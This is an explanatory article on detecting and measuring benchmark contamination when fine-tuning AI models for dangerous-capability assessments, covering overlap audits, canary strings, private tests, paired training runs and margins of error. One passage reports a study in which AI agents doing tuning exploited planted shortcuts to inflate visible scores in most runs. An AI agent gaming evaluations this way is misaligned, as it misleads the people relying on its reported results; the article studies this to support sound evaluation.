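*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, or about five million pairs. No pair shared a run of 13 words. The researchers then ranked the pairs by shared vocabulary (giving rare words more weight), by shared five-word runs, and by shared runs of eight words or mathematical symbols. For each group of test items, they gave a language model the full text of up to 20 top-ranked pairs. The model classified none of the 190 pairs it checked as contaminated.

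This is good evidence that the training tasks contain no copies of test items, but weaker evidence that they contain no semantic duplicates. All three rankings depended on wording, so a pair like the fridge and the garage in the bread example might never have reached the judge. The researchers also limited the number of pairs per benchmark rather than per question, so the judge received at most 15 of the 1,319 school mathematics questions in GSM8K. They compared only the task instructions, whereas the model trained on 2,852 recordings of another model carrying out the tasks.

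A hidden overlap is still fairly unlikely for most of these benchmarks. For example, a training task about correcting payroll records has little in common with school mathematics. In a dangerous-capability assessment, both sets deliberately cover the same subject, so the search would have to be more thorough.

*From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* audited far more data, 6,072,160 training and validation examples, and found no complete copy of any test question. The table shows how many questions shared a run of 13 words with the training pool.

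| Benchmark | Questions | Questions with a shared run |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-hard (mathematics) | 1,324 | 275 (20.8%) |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 12,032 | 112 (0.9%) |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 541 | 5 (0.9%) |
| BBH (reasoning) | 5,761 | 30 (0.5%) |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 756 | 1 (0.1%) |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1,192 | 1 (0.1%) |

A shared run of text may be only a stock phrase or a common formula, and the audit does not establish whether the 275 mathematics questions were leaks. If all 275 were leaks, and the model's accuracy were 85% on them and 45% on the rest, as in the earlier example, the score would be about 8 points too high. If none were leaks, the score would be accurate. A judge could have settled most of these cases with little effort. The audit also lists a search for matching meaning, but its table of results covers only the two searches by wording.

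An assessor who finds overlap can also drop the affected questions from the test instead of removing training data, as OpenAI did with some Cybench challenges. The simulated attacker then keeps all its material, but the test gets shorter. This works well if the overlap affects only a few questions on a long test, but not if it affects most of a short one.

### Tuning on one set and scoring once on another

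The assessor needs a development set for choosing training settings and deciding when to stop training. This set should test the same skill as the final test but come from different sources. The assessor should search it, too, for overlap with the final test, because choosing settings using near-copies of final test items amounts to tuning on the final test.

Separating the two sets matters even more when AI agents do the tuning. Prasad and colleagues gave seven agents small prediction tasks, each with a planted shortcut that raised the visible score but failed on hidden data. The agents exploited the shortcut in 57.1% of runs. Warning them against such shortcuts reduced the rate only slightly, from 60.2% to 54.0%.

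In the coin-flip task described earlier, accuracy was typically 25 points higher on the visible data than on the hidden data in runs that the judges called cheating, and half a point higher in the others. The judges had seen both scores, which explains part of this difference. Still, an assessor who lets agents run the fine-tuning should store the final test where the agents can't reach it.

The assessor opens the final test only after settling on the model, its tools and the number of attempts allowed per question. If someone then finds a faulty question, the assessor can correct it for every model and report the scores before and after the correction. If the assessor retrains the model after opening the test, the test becomes another development set, and a fair score requires new questions. The assessor can keep part of the test unopened as a reserve, but this makes the first score less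 precise.

The published account should give the exclusion rule, how many items each search removed from each source, and how many the judge flagged but the assessor kept. It should also give the score with and without the doubtful questions. The hazardous items themselves can go to an outside reviewer instead of being published.

### Private tests, marker strings, new tests and controls

Keeping questions or answers private stops them from spreading online. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends this to outside evaluators in its guide *Best Practice* (2026) as a way to reduce the risk of contamination. But private questions can still overlap with a developer's unpublished data, and the people who wrote them may have based them on public papers.

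Private questions also become less private over time, because a company that runs a model on its own servers receives the questions each time someone tests it. Outside evaluators can avoid this problem with open-weight models, which they can run without showing the developer any questions. Another drawback is that outsiders can't check private questions for errors. Hamin and Edelman suggest sharing data on a representative part of a test while holding the rest back.

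Authors who do publish a test can add a canary string to every file, a long random code that developers can search for to remove the files from training data. An assessor can easily search the fine-tuning data for this code. The original training data of an open-weight model are often unavailable, but the model itself may provide a clue to whether they included the code. *The benchmark leak* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, describes comparing the probability that a model gives to the real code with the probabilities it gives to random codes of the same length. If the model has never seen the real code, that code has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking above 999 random ones.

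The marker protects only the files that still contain it. A question that someone copies into a forum post or a model rewords no longer carries the marker. Developers can also delete the markers and keep the questions, although the blog post argues that most contamination is accidental. Finding the marker doesn't prove a leak either, because the model may have been trained on a page that discusses the benchmark without reproducing any questions.

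A third safeguard is to use a test written after the training data. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* relies partly on this safeguard. Three of its benchmarks date from late 2023, and several of its training collections were complete by 2021, so those collections can't contain the new questions. A later date doesn't prevent overlap if the new test reuses old questions. MMLU-Pro came out in 2024, but many of its questions come from the older MMLU, and the audit doesn't rely on dates alone to rule out a leak there.

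Dates don't help with newer training data either. For one later collection, the audit relies on the publisher's own filter, which excludes any dataset that overlaps with more than 2% of a suite of tests. Because the limit applies to each dataset separately, ten datasets just under it could together expose almost 20% of the questions if nobody also removed the matching items. New questions can also repeat old ideas, as the sequels in hacking competitions seem to do.

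A fourth safeguard is a control benchmark written by other authors, with the limits described earlier. The assessor should check that the control is not too hard and, before training, that the starting model still has room to improve on it. If the control draws on the same papers as the first test, overlap with the fine-tuning data can raise both scores and look like a real gain.

### Training the model twice

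The assessor can measure how much the exclusion rule lowers the model's performance by training the model twice. The first run uses everything an attacker could obtain, including public benchmarks and the papers behind the test questions, and the second uses only the data the rule allows. Both runs start from the same version of the model, which no longer refuses requests, and get the same amount of training. The assessor then searches for overlap between a private test and the larger training set before scoring both models on that test.

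These invented scores show how to read the result. The exposed test is one that may overlap with the training data.

| Version of the model | Exposed test | Private test |
|---|---|---|
| No longer refuses, but has no training on the subject | 40% | 25% |
| Trained under the exclusion rule | 45% | 30% |
| Trained on everything an attacker could obtain | 55% | 31% |

The exclusion rule lowers the score on the exposed test by 10 points, which could be inflation or skill. It lowers the score on the private test by only 1 point, so most of the 10 points were probably inflation and the rule removed little skill. If the private scores had been 30% with the rule and 40% without it, the rule would have hidden 10 points of skill that an attacker could have.

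The 31% figure in the table is the most useful for the release decision, because that model had all of the attacker's material but none of the answers. But the developer can't compare it with a threshold set for the exposed test. The developer would need to set a threshold for the private test in advance, either by having human experts take that test too or by some other method.

The design requires twice as much training, and a small difference between the runs could be chance. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* repeats each fine-tuning run three times with different random seeds and averages the scores, which would be a reasonable minimum here. As before, other text on the subject should replace the removed material. If the assessor only wants to know whether a model has hidden knowledge, they can instead train it on facts independent of the tested ones, as Deeb and Roger did.

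### Estimating the inflation

The same scores give an estimate of how much overlap added to the exposed test:

estimated inflation = (gain on the exposed test) − (gain on the clean test).

The clean test here is the private test, which has no known overlap with the fine-tuning data. Training on all the data raised the exposed test's score from 40% to 55% and the clean test's score from 25% to 31%, so overlap accounts for an estimated 15 − 6 = 9 percentage points of the exposed test's gain.

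The baseline for both gains must be a version of the model that no longer refuses. Suppose the exposed test contains openly dangerous questions, and the released model refuses half of those it could answer, so it scores 20% instead of 40%. The clean test contains only harmless questions, which it answers normally. With the released model as the baseline, the formula gives (55 − 20) − (31 − 25) = 29 points, but 20 of those points appear only because the model stopped refusing. The baseline version should also have had some practice with the format of both tests, so that the formula doesn't count gains from learning the format.

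The formula assumes that the training would have produced equal gains on both tests if there had been no overlap. This is a strong assumption, because a few points may be easier to gain on one test than on another. Two other assumptions are just as reasonable:

- **Equal change in the odds.** On the clean test, the odds of a right answer rose from 25:75 to 31:69, or by a factor of about 1.35. The same factor would take the exposed test from 40% to about 47%, which leaves 8 points of inflation.
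- **Equal share of errors corrected.** On the clean test, the model corrected 6 of every 75 errors, or 8%. Correcting 8% of the errors on the exposed test would take it from 40% to about 45%, which leaves 10 points.

The estimate is fairly stable in this example, but it can be badly wrong, as the programming experiment described earlier shows. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on semantic duplicates of half of MBPP, it scored 55.1% on that half, about 9 points above the 46.4% it had scored on the whole test before training. Its score on the control, HumanEval, rose by about 12 points, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the formula gives an inflation of 9 − 12 = −3 points. After training on exact duplicates, the model gained 17 points on that half and lost 6 on HumanEval, so the formula gives 23 points, more than the whole gain. A negative estimate, or one larger than the gain, suggests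 that the training affected scores on the two tests differently.

### What a small test cannot show

Test scores also vary by chance. If a model answers each of *n* questions once and its accuracy is *p*, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

| Number of questions | Margin at 36% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 52 | 13 points |
| 108 | 9 points |
| 500 | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points |

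OpenAI scored models on 52 TroubleshootingBench questions. On a test of that size, a score of 36% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 23% to 49%, so an assessor could not detect whether the score was inflated by 5 or even 10 points.

The inflation estimate is even less certain because it combines four scores. If the exposed and clean tests in the example had 100 questions each, and the assessor used different questions before and after training, the margin of error on the 9-point estimate would be about 18 points.

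Scoring the same questions before and after training helps, because hard questions then lower both scores and much of the effect cancels out. Only the questions whose result changes affect the gain. Let *b* be the share that change from wrong to right and *c* the share that change from right to wrong. The gain is *b* − *c*, and its margin is

1.96 × √((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n*).

Suppose that on the exposed test 20 answers change from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. The gain is 15 points with a margin of about 9, compared with about 14 for separate sets of questions. On the clean test, 9 answers improve and 3 get worse, so the gain is 6 points with a margin of about 7. The estimated inflation is the difference between the gains, 9 points, and its margin falls from 18 points to between 11 and 12. The estimate is therefore compatible with no inflation. Reducing the margin to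 9 points would take about 165 questions on each test, compared with about 420 for separate sets of questions.

Results for individual questions also show where the gain came from. If most of the newly correct answers are to questions with a close match in the training data, overlap is a more likely explanation than if they are spread evenly over the test.

These margins don't include the variation between training runs, which the assessor has to measure by repeating the training. They also don't account for differences in difficulty between questions. The report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question. With results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks, this method often gave more precise estimates than current techniques. An assessor comparing only a few AI models might gain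 less precision because there would be less data for estimating difficulty.

### What official guidance asks for

The guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model trained on a benchmark's contents or format may score higher than it would on unseen data. It also says that an evaluator can underestimate a model through poor elicitation or misjudge it because the elicitation overfits. It advises evaluators to record every change they make to improve performance, the reason for it and its effect on the results, and to check whether a test has enough questions to detect the differences they care about. The guide does not cover the interpretation of results or tests of AI agents, which include most hacking challenges, although it says that many of its practices also apply to agent tests.

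The guide builds on NIST's draft AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments on the draft until the end of March 2026, acknowledges that consistent practices for AI testing are only beginning to emerge. NIST has since started to run private tests itself, through a programme announced in July 2026 that keeps its test data from developers to prevent contamination, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme begins with models that interpret images in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, so it won't immediately supply a private test of dangerous capabilities.

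The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) deals with contamination more directly. Its safety chapter advises developers of the most capable general-purpose models on how to comply with EU law. The code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested it may indicate which norms will shape expectations worldwide.

Under the code, model evaluations should have "internal validity", meaning results that are as accurate as possible in the test setting. Its examples of good evidence for this include "preventing use of test data in training", such as by separating training and test sets and respecting marker strings. They also include large enough samples and disclosure of how a developer creates and manages new tests. Developers may use other evidence.

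The same code requires elicitation that matches the capabilities of likely misusers, who would have no reason to exclude text that carries a marker string. A developer can meet both requirements by training on everything an attacker could obtain except the test questions and their duplicates. The code's glossary doesn't specify whether the papers a question is based on count as test data, so a developer could train on those papers or remove them and claim to follow the code either way. An outsider could compare the scores of developers that made different choices only if each published its exclusion rule.
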